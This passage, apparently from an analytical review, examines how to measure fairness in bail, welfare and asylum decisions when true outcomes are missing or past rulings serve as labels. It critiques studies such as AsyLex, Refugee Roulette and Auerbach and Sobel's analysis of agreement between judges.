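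The October 2026 draft does not apply the method to real cases. Work continues on how to account for sampling error without assumptions about selection, so a plaintiff could not yet use that version to show that an improvement was more than chance. The draft does provide a statistical test for the easier situation in which selection depends only on recorded facts and there is overlap.

### Collecting the missing outcomes

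Many agencies would rather have a model predict the missing outcomes and then calculate fairness metrics from the completed data. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in those predictions affect the result. For a comparison of base rates, the measured gap between groups 1 and 0 is

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

where r is the share of a group with missing outcomes and ε is the model's average error for those people. In the first example, 30 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B are in detention. If the model underestimates the offence rate of detained people by 10 points in both groups, the estimated base rate will be 3 points too low for group A and 5 points too low for group B. The model is equally wrong about both groups, but it still distorts the gap by 2 points.

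The formula suggests two remedies: improving the predictions for rejected people, or rejecting fewer people from the groups that are hardest to predict. Valdrighi and colleagues built an algorithm called SELLF that does both. It makes decisions repeatedly and sometimes accepts people whose prospects are uncertain, partly to learn how they turn out.

SELLF was tested in simulations based on real data. In a lending simulation, three fairness algorithms that learned only from accepted applicants ended with equal opportunity gaps of 30 to 41 points, about the same as an algorithm that ignored fairness. SELLF's gap was 3 points, and an algorithm with access to every true outcome had a gap of 5. However, SELLF made less money. It started with 1,000 units and finished with 1,246, while the algorithms with large gaps finished with about 1,625. In a simulation of admission to a Brazilian exam course,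 no algorithm reached the target gap of 5 points.

The method's guarantees require every kind of person to have some chance of acceptance. For a lender, this means approving some doubtful loans. To improve its statistics, a court would have to release some defendants it considers dangerous, and it is hard to see how a judge could justify that to anyone they later harmed. A version of SELLF that never accepted the least promising applicants also met the target in the lending simulation. A court might therefore limit random releases to borderline cases, but the outcomes of the highest-risk defendants would then remain unknown.

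Welfare offices are in a better position because they can investigate a random sample of the claims they would otherwise leave alone. Suppose an office flags 100 of 1,000 claims and finds that 40 of them are irregular. It then checks 90 of the other 900 at random and finds 9 irregular ones, which suggests that it missed about 90. The office therefore caught roughly 40 of 130 irregular claims, a true positive rate of 31 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 49 per cent, and comparing groups would require a random sample of unflagged claims from each. The checks also burden honest claimants whom the office had no reason to suspect.

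## When the past decision is treated as the correct answer

A tribunal that rules on a legal entitlement, unlike a bail court or a welfare office, usually cannot find out later whether it was right. Researchers therefore tend to use its rulings as the correct answers. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes this as the usual practice when developers have no unbiased ground truth.

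Most of this research is in legal judgment prediction, where a model predicts a court's ruling from a description of the case. For some purposes the ruling is the right label. A lawyer advising a client, for example, wants to know how the court will rule, even if that ruling would be wrong. For this use, equal recall means that the model correctly predicts the same share of winning cases in each group. Equal recall is much weaker evidence that the court or the model treats the groups fairly.

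### A model that copies the tribunal

Suppose that groups A and B each file 200 claims, of which 100 are valid and 100 are invalid. A tribunal grants 90 of the valid claims in group A but only 50 in group B, and it grants no invalid claims. An analyst who uses the rulings as labels replaces Y* with D, so equal opportunity becomes

P(Ŷ=1 | D=1, G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | D=1, G=b)

This metric compares how often, in each group, a model grants the claims that the tribunal granted. It leaves out the 50 valid claims that the tribunal refused in group B, because the record lists them as negatives.

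One hypothetical model copies every ruling. Another makes the same decisions as the tribunal in group A, but in group B it grants 90 valid claims, including the 50 that the tribunal granted.

| | Copying model, group A | Copying model, group B | Second model, group A | Second model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall against the rulings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate against the rulings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
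| Accuracy against the rulings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Recall against the law | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate against the law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The copying model passes every test against the rulings, although it refuses half of group B's valid claims. The second model treats the groups equally under the law, but when it is scored against the rulings, it has 40 false positives in group B. The tribunal refused 150 claims in that group, so the false positive rate is 40/150, or 27 per cent, compared with zero in group A. The second model still satisfies equal opportunity because it grants everything the tribunal granted, but it fails equalized odds. To satisfy equalized odds, a developer would have to make the model wrongly refuse valid claims in group B again or grant claims that the tribunal refused in group A, nearly all of which are invalid.

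Recall against past rulings mostly measures how predictable the rulings are. If officials refuse a group's claims by a simple rule, such as disbelieving anyone without a passport, a model can learn the rule and its recall will be high. Recall will be low if officials decide erratically, because there is no pattern to learn. A group that officials treat harshly but consistently can therefore have the highest recall.

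### Earlier fairness studies of court data

Sargent and Weber (2021) describe *Identifying biases in legal data* as the first work to apply algorithmic fairness metrics to legal data. They studied two decisions in drug and theft cases from Cook County, Illinois: whether the defendant got bail without paying upfront, and whether the charge was reduced. For each decision, they trained a model of a "typical" judge on the recorded decisions. They then trained a model of a "fair" judge on the same records, with demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity as an added constraint, and treated the difference between the two models as a measure of bias.

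With the demographic parity constraint, this is a reasonable way to describe a gap in decision rates. The other two constraints only require the "fair" judge to agree with the real judges equally often in each group. In one test on drug cases, imposing demographic parity reduced the gap in decision rates from 6.8 to 0.2 percentage points but raised the gap in true positive rates from 1.4 to 9.1 points. The wider gap in true positive rates is not necessarily a drawback, because a true positive here is a defendant whom a real judge also favoured. If the real judges were biased, a fairer model should disagree with them more often about one group than about the other.

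In *Equality before the Law* (2021), Wang, Xiao and colleagues measured inconsistency in sentencing without treating any ruling as correct. They divided Chinese criminal cases by region or by the defendant's gender and trained a separate model, or "virtual judge", on each group. Every virtual judge then predicted prison terms for the same test cases. The inconsistency score is the standard deviation of the predictions for each case, averaged over all the test cases, after rescaling by the spread of actual sentences.

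In the tribunal example, a virtual judge trained on group A's rulings would grant about 90 per cent of valid claims, and one trained on group B's would grant about 50 per cent. This difference would reveal the gap that equal opportunity missed, but not which judge was closer to the law. The method also requires the case descriptions to contain everything that legitimately affects the result.

Wang and colleagues tested the score by planting known inconsistencies in copies of the same cases. The score correlated with the planted inconsistencies at 0.94 or higher. It stayed above zero even when they planted none, because the models make errors, so a small positive score does not prove unequal treatment. In the real cases, they found much less inconsistency between genders than between regions.

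Researchers still often treat the court's ruling as the correct answer, so a prediction counts as an error whenever it differs from that ruling. *HALF* (2025), a fairness test for language models, includes 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and uses the violations recorded in them as labels. Nearly half of its test cases did not state the applicant's gender, so a language model inferred it from the judgment where it could. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) computes equalized odds for predicted rulings and describes the metric as measuring whether errors are distributed equitably.

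### Which ruling counts as correct

An analyst who accepts rulings as labels still has to choose between them when they conflict. A seven-judge Chamber decides most cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and a few go on to the 17-judge Grand Chamber, which may reach a different result. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, treated the Grand Chamber's rulings as correct and asked what to do with Chamber cases that never reached it.

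Researchers compared nine methods of handling Chamber cases, each of which rests on an assumption that nobody can verify. The usual method is to assume that the Grand Chamber would have agreed with the Chamber. Another is to discard the Chamber cases, and several use the individual judges' votes. If a Chamber found a violation by four votes to three, one method labels the case a violation, another no violation, a third gives it a value of 0.57, and a fourth leaves it out because the judges were not unanimous.

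Steging and Zbiegień scored the models on a scale where 100 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance. Models trained on unchanged Chamber rulings scored 14 on later Chamber cases and −5 on later Grand Chamber cases. Models trained only on Grand Chamber rulings scored 0 on the Chamber cases and 19 on the Grand Chamber cases. The test set had only 34 Grand Chamber cases, and scores varied widely between training runs, so this is not good evidence that one method is better than another. The results do suggest that a model can score reasonably well against one court's rulings and fail against another's, so its recall for any group would also depend on which court's rulings are treated as correct. Grand Chamber rulings are final because of the court's authority, which doesn't guarantee that they are right.

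Judges on the same court can also differ. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), simple decision trees fitted to one judge's decisions mispredicted the decision in about 6 per cent of that judge's cases. Their error rates rose sharply on other judges' cases, and some trees were wrong more than half the time.

### The AsyLex study

*AsyLex* (Barale, Klaisoongnoen and colleagues, 2023) contains 59,112 published Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022. *When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale and colleagues, 2025) uses this collection to examine whether common machine-learning methods can assess fairness in refugee law. The study compares the results of three methods with one another because it had no list of correct decisions.

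The simplest method was to compare grant rates. These ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across judges, and across years from 2.5 per cent in 2000 to 40.1 per cent in 2012. The rate in Ottawa was 28.4 percentage points lower than in Winnipeg, and differences between cities remained after controlling for the most common countries of origin. Women, minors and LGBTQIA+ claimants all had below-average rates.

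For the second method, Barale and colleagues used a language model to convert each decision into a list of numbers that represents its wording, then used an algorithm to sort the decisions into two clusters of similar texts. Grants made up 7.2 per cent of the decisions in one cluster and 40.6 per cent in the other. The low-grant cluster contained more language about credibility, and the high-grant cluster contained more about family ties and vulnerability. The clusters did not differ significantly in the claimant's gender or in the year or city of the decision.

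The third method used two models to predict the result. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, used extracted features such as the hearing date, the judge and the claimant's country, while a neural network used the text of the decision. Barale and colleagues then checked equal opportunity by comparing each model's recall across groups, with a grant as the positive outcome.

| | Grant rate | Recall, random forest | Recall, neural network |
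|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 26.3% | 82.7% | 99.8% |
| Women | 20.0% | 80.8% | 99.8% |
| Men | not reported | 86.1% | 97.8% |
| Cases with minors | 16.4% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| LGBTQIA+ claimants | 12.2% | 93.9% | 98.1% |

Recall is 5.3 points higher for men in the random forest and 2 points higher for women in the neural network. Both models are tested on the same rulings, so the direction of the gap depends on the model and cannot be a finding about the tribunal. The random forest also has its highest recall for LGBTQIA+ claimants, who have the lowest grant rate in the table. This only means that when a judge granted such a claim, the model usually predicted it, yet under equal opportunity these claimants would count as the best-served group. Barale and colleagues say that these recall figures are hard to interpret without knowing which decisions were correct.

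Barale and colleagues also measured how much each kind of feature contributed to the random forest's predictions. Contextual features, such as the date, judge and city, accounted for 37 per cent of the total, and references and procedure for 31 per cent. Claimants' characteristics accounted for 15 per cent, as did "legally salient" features such as credibility and the ground of persecution. The researchers conclude that the model relied mainly on institutional patterns rather than legal reasons.

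Finally, they repeated the analysis on a "controlled subset" of 592 decisions by six judges, three who had refused every claim and three with above-average grant rates. Minors and LGBTQIA+ claimants appeared disproportionately before the judges who always refused. Their results were better by 20 and 54 points before the other three judges.

The methods often disagreed about where disparities existed:

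| Disparity by | Grant rates | Text clusters | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | Yes | No | Yes |
| City | Yes | No | No |
| Claimant's characteristics | Yes | Country only | No |
| Judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal ground | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When two methods found a disparity, they could still describe it differently. In the subset, the judges who always refused cited religion and nationality more often than the other judges did, but the cluster containing most of their decisions was marked by social group and political opinion. From such results, Barale and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can reliably evaluate legal fairness, and that current machine-learning methods are fundamentally limited in this task.

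### Weaknesses in the evidence

**The neural network may have been given the outcome it was meant to predict.** According to the study, its input was the full text of each decision, which includes the final ruling. The study does not mention removing the ruling, although this would have been feasible because the *Dataset Card for AsyLex* lists a separate file of the sentences that state the outcome. In the 2023 paper, a model given only those sentences identified the result with 99.3 per cent accuracy. Models given only the cover page information reached at most 74.8 per cent, barely better than the 72.4 per cent from always predicting refusal.

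Barale, Klaisoongnoen and colleagues checked the outcome of 1,682 cases by hand and used a classifier to label the rest from the sentences that announce the result. If the network's input also included those sentences, its recall of 99.8 per cent for women shows little more than that tribunals state their decisions clearly in women's cases.

The problem is common in this field. *The Judge Variable* points out that France's Court of Cassation introduces an appellant's argument with one stock phrase when it rejects an appeal and a slightly different one when it overturns the ruling. Models that read these judgments have reached 98.6 per cent accuracy, probably by detecting such cues. A genuine forecast uses only information available before the ruling.

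The study's results table lists 93.8 per cent as a macro F1 score for the six-judge subset, although its text describes the figure as the highest accuracy reached. An F1 score combines recall with positive predictive value, and macro F1 averages the scores for grants and refusals. The same model's accuracy on test cases was 77.0 per cent.

These two figures cannot describe the same predictions. Let E be the share of cases that a model gets wrong, and let T₁ and T₀ be the shares that it correctly predicts as grants and as refusals. Then

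macro F1 = ½ × [2T₁/(2T₁ + E) + 2T₀/(2T₀ + E)]

Since T₁ + T₀ = 1 − E, this average is highest when T₁ and T₀ are equal, and it then comes to exactly 1 − E, the accuracy. Macro F1 can therefore never exceed accuracy in a two-outcome problem. The study labels only its accuracy figures as test results, so the F1 scores may come from the training stage, in which the researchers artificially balanced the two outcomes. The accuracy figures are the safer guide, and they are much less impressive:

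| Features given to the random forest | Test accuracy, full dataset | Test accuracy, six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Facts known before the hearing | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| Dates, city, type of hearing, judge and similar | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Judge only | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| Claimant's characteristics | 73.0% | 72.4% |
| Credibility, legal ground and other reasons | 74.1% | 72.0% |
| All features | 79.1% | 77.0% |
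| No model: predict refusal every time | 72.9% | 72.1% |

**The evidence that procedure outweighs law is weak.** On the full dataset, the legal reasons predicted decisions slightly better than the dates, cities and judges did. These contextual features did clearly better only among the six judges. The researchers had chosen three of those judges because they never granted a claim, so knowing the judge was bound to help.

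The 31 per cent for "references and procedure" also includes legal citations and the evidence supporting the claim, which a lawyer would consider relevant to the merits. Dates can be legally relevant too, because conditions in a claimant's country change. In the 2023 paper's tests, the software that extracted the features found 94 per cent of the dates in the text but only 43 per cent of the legal grounds, and a model can't give much weight to a reason that is missing from its data. The study also measured a feature's importance by how much it helps to separate the outcomes within the trees, which tends to favour features with many distinct values, such as dates.

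The study states that about 92 per cent of the cases come from the Refugee Appeal Division, but the 2023 paper gives this figure only for the 23,022 documents in which software could identify the tribunal. The division opened in December 2012, and about 45 per cent of the documents date from 2012 or earlier, so its share of the whole collection must be much lower. One of the two sample documents in the 2023 paper comes from the Immigration Appeal Division, which hears other kinds of immigration case. If the collection contains many such documents, some of the differences in language and results could be due to the type of case.

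A high share of appeals would still matter, because people who win at their first hearing rarely appear in appeal data. Suppose 100 men and 100 women claim protection, and 60 of each qualify. The first tribunal recognizes 40 of the qualifying men and 52 of the qualifying women. It refuses everyone else, and all of them appeal. An appeal tribunal that made no mistakes would grant 20 of the men's 60 appeals, or 33 per cent, and 8 of the women's 48, or 17 per cent. An analyst who saw only the appeals might conclude that the system was harder on women, when the first tribunal had been harder on men. The lower grant rates for women, minors and LGBTQIA+ claimants could arise this way, or they could reflect real disadvantage.

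Some of the comparisons are also based on few cases. The collection has only 183 documents from 2000, the year with the 2.5 per cent grant rate, and about 135 known to come from Winnipeg. The 2023 paper lists a clear grant or refusal for only 26,655 of the 59,112 documents. Of these, 26.3 per cent were grants, which matches the average rate in the later study, so that study's grant rates are probably based on fewer than half of the documents.

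**The researchers chose the six judges by their results.** They formed the two groups by grant rate, so the very strong statistical difference the study reports between the groups' grant rates is built in. The better results before the high-grant judges are also partly built in, because any claimant does at least as well before a judge who sometimes grants claims as before one who never does. If the comparison is with the judges who always refused, the 20 and 54 points are the other judges' grant rates for minors and LGBTQIA+ claimants.

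The three methods can give different results without contradicting each other because they measure different things. Comparing grant rates shows whether a group wins less often. Clustering shows whether the wording of the decisions differs. Feature importance shows whether knowing the group improves a prediction once the model has the other features. LGBTQIA+ claimants had a grant rate of 12.2 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent overall. This is a large disparity, but refusal is the best guess at either rate, so the disparity alone would not change a prediction. A method that was not designed to find this kind of disparity can miss it.

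Given these problems, the study supports only the conclusion that three fairly simple methods, applied to this collection, could not separate lawful differences from unlawful ones. This is narrower than the conclusion Barale and colleagues draw. The study did not test methods designed to identify causes, such as comparing judges who receive cases at random. It also did not plant a known bias in the data, as Wang and colleagues did, to see whether the methods would find it. The argument about recall is sound, but it doesn't depend on the Canadian data, since the example of the copying tribunal leads to the same result. Barale and colleagues suggest that future datasets mark the legal reasons in each decision, which would at least address the weakness in the extracted features.

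### The same findings read as proof of unfairness

*The Judge Variable* draws almost the opposite lesson from the study. It acknowledges Barale and colleagues' warning that a disparity is not necessarily unfair, but says their results reveal a system in which fairness is "critically compromised". It argues that the models relied on illegitimate signals, above all the judge's identity, and that outcomes depend more on which judge a claimant gets than on the merits.

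The study does not support this. Given only the judge's identity, the random forest was right 73.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.9 per cent for predicting refusal every time. F1 rose from 89.8 on the full dataset to 93.8 on the six judges, which *The Judge Variable* treats as confirmation that the model had learned the judges' habits, but test accuracy fell from 79.1 to 77.0 per cent. The claim about luck also requires random assignment, and Barale and colleagues infer from their own figures that the tribunal did not assign cases randomly. A judge who refuses every claim may be hostile to refugees or may receive unusually weak cases. Grant rates ranging from none to all are a reason to examine how cases reach each judge, but the study does not do this.

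*The Judge Variable* has stronger evidence of its own, from 18,937 French rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. It compares specialist models, each trained on the rulings of one of 13 judges, with a general model trained on the rulings of many other judges. The best specialist reached an F1 score of 92.9, compared with 82.6 for the best general model. But these scores come from different test cases, and the specialist's test set had only 63 rulings. In another run on the same 63 rulings, the general model scored 88.6 and the specialist 86.5. Across all 13 judges, the specialists usually did better on their own judge's cases, by a margin that varied with the algorithm.

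The parents' requests and the child's stated preference were the most useful features in these custody models, making up 59 per cent of total feature importance in the general model. French judges may rule only on what the parties ask for, so the strongest predictors were legally relevant. But the features came from the written rulings and included assessments of each parent's fitness to care for the child. A judge who had decided in favour of the mother might describe the father less favourably, and a model would then be predicting the ruling partly from the judge's justification for it. The specialist models could also have learned what cases in a particular city were like rather than how a particular judge decides. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare judges who hear similar cases.

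## Comparing judges with one another

If judges in the same court receive similar cases, their results should be similar too. An analyst can check this without knowing which results were correct.

Comparing judges can also reveal unfairness that does not show up in comparisons between groups. Suppose a tribunal has two judges, one who grants every claim and one who refuses every claim, and a clerk assigns each case by tossing a coin. In every group, about half of the valid claims and half of the invalid ones succeed. The tribunal therefore satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, even though the outcome of each case depends only on the coin toss.

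In *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, Auerbach and Sobel (2026) call this approach a "community standard", under which officials who decide differently from their colleagues should be reviewed more closely. They contrast it with a "gold standard", which tests every official on the same model cases. Model cases may not resemble real ones, and officials who know the expected answers may still decide differently in practice.

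### Refugee Roulette

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) made this comparison famous, using records of 140,428 asylum rulings that American immigration judges made between January 2000 and August 2004. Its main comparisons use 78,459 of these rulings, from 17 busy courts, on applicants from 15 countries whose nationals often won asylum. Court administrators mostly assigned cases through an automated process that balanced workloads and ignored the merits, so judges in the same building should have received similar cases.

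The researchers counted judges as outliers if their grant rates were more than 50 per cent above or below their court's average. Where the average was 30 per cent, this meant a rate below 15 or above 45 per cent.

| Court and applicants | Lowest judge's grant rate | Court average | Highest judge's grant rate | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% | 50% of judges |
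| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% | 45% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% | 28% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% | 14% |

Each of these judges had decided at least 50 cases from the country in question. A judge who grants 30 per cent of claims in the long run would usually grant between 17 and 43 per cent of any 50, so chance cannot explain differences this large. The outlier test is also lopsided, because no judge could exceed New York's average for Albanians by 50 per cent without granting more than 100 per cent of claims. The judge who granted 96 per cent therefore did not count as an outlier.

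Asylum officers, who interview many applicants before their cases reach court, differed just as much. In one regional office, 31 of 52 officers were outliers in Chinese cases, and one officer decided 273 of these cases without granting any. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues concluded that a clerk's assignment of the file was the most important moment in many cases.

They did not conclude that the outliers were wrong, since a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be deciding correctly while stricter colleagues pull the average down. They also opposed quotas, because nobody knows the right grant rate. They recommended better training, more careful hiring and stronger appeals, and suggested that judges with very high and very low grant rates discuss cases together. *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a response by the immigration scholar Stephen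 Legomsky, who also cautioned against drastic remedies.

### Comparing judges with eligible peers

Auerbach and Sobel argue that raw grant rates are a poor basis for comparing judges. Suppose two judges would each grant 70 per cent of strong claims and 20 per cent of weak ones. If one hears 80 strong claims and 20 weak ones, and the other hears 20 strong and 80 weak, their grant rates will be 60 and 30 per cent, entirely because their cases differ.

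Even when a court assigns cases randomly, some judges receive more cases of a particular type, such as those involving children. Judges also join and leave, and a judge who retired in 2008 could not have received a case filed in 2013. Auerbach and Sobel therefore compare each judge only with colleagues who could have received the same case. For each case, they randomly pick an alternate from the judges who held initial hearings in that court on the same day.

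Nobody knows how the alternate judge would have ruled, so the researchers use a statistical model to estimate each judge's probability of granting the case. The model uses facts about the judge and about the application, such as the applicant's nationality and language and the date of filing. This method assumes that cases with the same recorded facts are assigned to judges effectively at random, and that judges would have treated the cases they did not receive as they treated similar cases they did receive.

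The study covers 92,218 asylum applications filed between May 2007 and September 2014 in the 16 busiest courts, all by people who applied before they had a judge. It leaves out people who applied only after the government began removal proceedings, because some of them may have known who their judge was when they decided whether to apply.

### Disparity and agreement

Auerbach and Sobel distinguish disparity, a gap between judges' grant rates on comparable cases, from agreement, which is how often two judges would reach the same result on the same case. They accuse earlier researchers of confusing the two. Their example is a pair of judges who each grant asylum 50 per cent of the time. There is no disparity between them, but their agreement could be anything:

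| In 100 cases | Both grant | Only the first grants | Only the second grants | Both refuse | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They favour the same applicants | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Their decisions are unrelated | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| They favour opposite applicants | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Bounds on agreement follow from the two grant rates, p and q. Let x be the share of cases that both judges would grant. The share that both would refuse is then 1 − p − q + x, so

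agreement = 1 − p − q + 2x

The judges cannot both grant more cases than the stricter one grants, so x is at most the smaller of p and q. If p and q add up to more than 1, some overlap is unavoidable, and x is at least p + q − 1. Otherwise it can be zero. Substituting these limits gives

|1 − p − q| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |p − q|

Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, had already used the same example and derived equivalent bounds. He tested them on two Supreme Court justices who vote on the same cases, so their actual rate of disagreement is known. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in a liberal direction 29 per cent of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 per cent. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed in 33 to 91 per cent of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41 per cent.

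Disparities in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a judge is 20 points more generous than colleagues towards Chinese applicants and 20 points less generous towards an equal number of Indian applicants, the average gap is zero. Auerbach and Sobel therefore also calculate the average size of the gap regardless of direction, which would be 20 points for this judge.

### Estimates for 2007 to 2014

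The average size of the gap was 21 points in New York, which heard more than a third of the cases, and 5.8 points in Los Angeles. The agreement estimates depend more on assumptions because the grant rates provide only bounds.

To narrow the bounds, Auerbach and Sobel make two assumptions about evidence that the records leave out, such as the strength of an applicant's testimony. They assume that two judges given the same file would decide independently, and that evidence that made one judge more favourable would not make the other less favourable. Suppose 100 applicants look identical in the records, but 50 have convincing evidence. Two judges would each grant 80 per cent of the claims with convincing evidence and 20 per cent of the rest. Each would grant half of the claims overall, so if their decisions were unrelated, they would agree on half of the cases. Because both respond to the evidence,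 they agree on 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

Agreement must then be at least as high as the recorded facts alone imply. How much higher it is depends on a number, α, which the data cannot determine. The unrecorded evidence does nothing to align judges' decisions when α = 0, and aligns them as much as the recorded facts do when α = 1.

| Assumption | Average agreement, 16 courts |
|---|---|
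| Lowest value the grant rates allow | 62.7% |
| Unrecorded evidence has no effect (α = 0) | 73% |
| Same effect as recorded facts (α = 1) | 78.2% |
| Twice the effect (α = 2) | 82.7% |
| Three times the effect (α = 3) | 85.9% |
| Highest value the grant rates allow | 88.4% |

Auerbach and Sobel consider α = 1 more than reasonable, because the records contain nothing about the merits of individual claims. They compare the resulting 78.2 per cent to a court where seven out of eight judges would reach the same result in each case, so two judges picked at random would agree 75 per cent of the time. They conclude that disparity was limited and potential agreement was substantial, and that blanket condemnation of the immigration judges is largely unsubstantiated.

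The comparison with seven judges out of eight is only one way to interpret the average. Agreement of 78 per cent would also fit a large court whose judges were unanimous in 56 per cent of cases and evenly divided in the other 44 per cent. Applicants in the second group would each have a 50 per cent chance of success.

Agreement also varied between courts. With α at 0, it was 63 per cent in Chicago and 78 per cent in Washington, although their grant rates were similar, at 30 and 34 per cent. Where judges grant very few applications, high agreement is almost automatic. Atlanta's grant rate was 1.7 per cent, and two judges who each granted 1.7 per cent of applications at random would agree about 97 per cent of the time.

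### The case for calling it roulette

A large gap in grant rates limits how often judges can agree on the same cases, so the disparities in the most extreme courts in *Refugee Roulette* also suggest substantial disagreement. If Miami's strictest and most generous judges had decided the same Colombian cases at their rates of 5 and 88 per cent, they would have disagreed on at least 83 per cent of them. Differences in their cases could explain the gap only if one judge had been assigned mostly weak claims and the other mostly strong ones. Auerbach and Sobel rightly object that the largest gap in a court is not typical, but half of the Miami judges were outliers in Colombian cases.

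Their own correction for the mix of cases also made little difference to the most unusual judges in New York. Seven of the 20 busiest judges there had grant rates at least 22 percentage points from the court's average, and the correction brought only one of the seven noticeably closer to their colleagues.

The best argument against the paper's conclusion that luck plays a small role uses its own preferred estimate, that the assigned judge and the alternate would agree in 78.2 per cent of cases. At that rate, they would disagree on 218 of every 1,000 cases. About 296 of every 1,000 applicants won asylum. If alternates grant asylum about as often overall, half of the 218 disagreements involve people who won but would have lost before the alternate. Those 109 people are 37 per cent of the winners. The share would be about 20 per cent even at the highest agreement the grant rates allow. It is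 hard to call this a small role for luck when losing can mean deportation to a country where the applicant faces persecution.

Two features of the study may also make judges look more alike than they were. It counts every case that did not end in a grant as "not granted", including withdrawn or abandoned applications and cases that courts closed for other reasons. Only 10.3 per cent of cases ended in a denial, and about 60 per cent ended in neither a grant nor a denial. If one judge would deny a claim and another would close the case without ruling, the study counts them as agreeing. This choice is sensible because applicants may withdraw because they drew a strict judge, and excluding them would hide that effect. The study also attributes each result to the first judge, even though a different judge presided over the last proceeding in 28.7 per cent of cases. This avoids bias from non-random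 reassignments, but it probably blurs differences between judges.

*Judicial Errors: Evidence from Refugee Appeals* obtained tighter bounds by using Canadian decisions made in more than one stage. It found that judges would disagree on at least 17 per cent of appeals, though they approved only 14 per cent on average. It also rejected the common assumption that a lenient judge would approve everyone a stricter judge would. Judges therefore differ in which cases they find convincing, as well as in how much evidence they demand. For example, one judge may find a detailed account credible while another thinks the applicant rehearsed it. These differences cast doubt on Auerbach and Sobel's assumption about unrecorded evidence, but do not disprove it.

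Large gaps persisted in American courts after *Refugee Roulette*. *Asylum System* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), also described significant variation across courts and judges. *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*, from the research centre TRAC at Syracuse University, listed denial rates from 9.4 to 97.1 per cent among 21 judges in San Francisco, but only from 64.3 to 78.8 per cent in Orlando.

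*Refugee Roulette* and the 2026 study cover different years and count different outcomes, so the newer figures do not correct the older ones. Auerbach and Sobel have the better method for comparing judges and show that a table of grant rates cannot measure agreement. But their results are compatible with the central complaint of *Refugee Roulette*, that many applicants would have had a different result before another judge.

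### Bail magistrates in Houston

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* found much less consistency among magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Its data cover 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates between 2020 and 2025. In each case the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or set an amount to pay.

The researchers matched a case from one magistrate with two similar cases, one from the same magistrate and one from another. They gave extra weight to important facts such as the type of offence and the defendant's age, and repeated this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. Similar cases had the same result 76 per cent of the time before the same magistrate, but only about 55 per cent of the time before different ones. The researchers describe the second figure as close to random guessing.

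Magistrates refused personal bonds in 82.5 per cent of cases. Two magistrates who each refused that share at random would agree 71 per cent of the time, so 50 per cent is the wrong benchmark for guessing. Agreement of 55 per cent is even lower, which could happen if magistrates' release rates differed widely. For example, if one released 10 per cent of defendants at random and another released 60 per cent, they would agree 42 per cent of the time. The drop in agreement from 76 to 55 per cent is better evidence of inconsistency than the comparison with a coin toss.

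Matching cases also tends to understate agreement. In the earlier example, two judges agreed on 68 per cent of files because both saw the same evidence. If each judge instead ruled on a different applicant, and the two applicants looked identical in the records, the rulings would match only 50 per cent of the time. The Houston figures therefore cannot show how often two magistrates would disagree about the same defendant, and they are not directly comparable with the asylum estimates.

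The study also removed about 18 per cent of cases because no simple model of the magistrate's decisions could predict them. The researchers read 100 of these cases and found that all involved errors on forms, charges from outside the county or details missing from the database. Removing the 18 per cent reduces noise, but also makes each magistrate look more rule-bound and may exaggerate the differences between magistrates.

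Some of those differences matter for group fairness. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important variables for predicting decisions. This does not show which way race affected the decisions, or whether it was a proxy for something missing from the data. The study also reports that models trained on two magistrates' decisions made different predictions in 94 per cent of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. The two magistrates never ruled on the same cases, so their actual decisions could not be compared directly.

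Some courts provide direct evidence of disagreement because several judges rule on each case. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) suggests using disagreement on such panels to set realistic limits for courts where judges sit alone. Fischman warns that panel members discuss their cases and often try to reach consensus, so they may agree more than judges who decide separately.

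### When every judge makes the same mistake

Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way, so they agree 100 per cent of the time. If a third judge joins who decides every case correctly, average agreement falls to 33 per cent, because only one of the three possible pairs still agrees. Yet the court has become more accurate, since with equal caseloads the share of wrong decisions falls from 100 to 67 per cent.

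Differences between judges can still reveal a minimum amount of error. Suppose that every case has one correct answer, and that 30 per cent of cases should be granted. A judge who grants 50 per cent must be wrong in at least 20 per cent of cases. When the correct share is unknown, the average error is smallest if the median judge's grant rate is the correct one. One of Fischman's hypothetical courts has seven judges with grant rates of 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 per cent. The median is 30 per cent, and the judges' average distance from it is about 13 points. If cases are randomly assigned and caseloads are equal, at least about 13 per cent of the court's decisions must be wrong.

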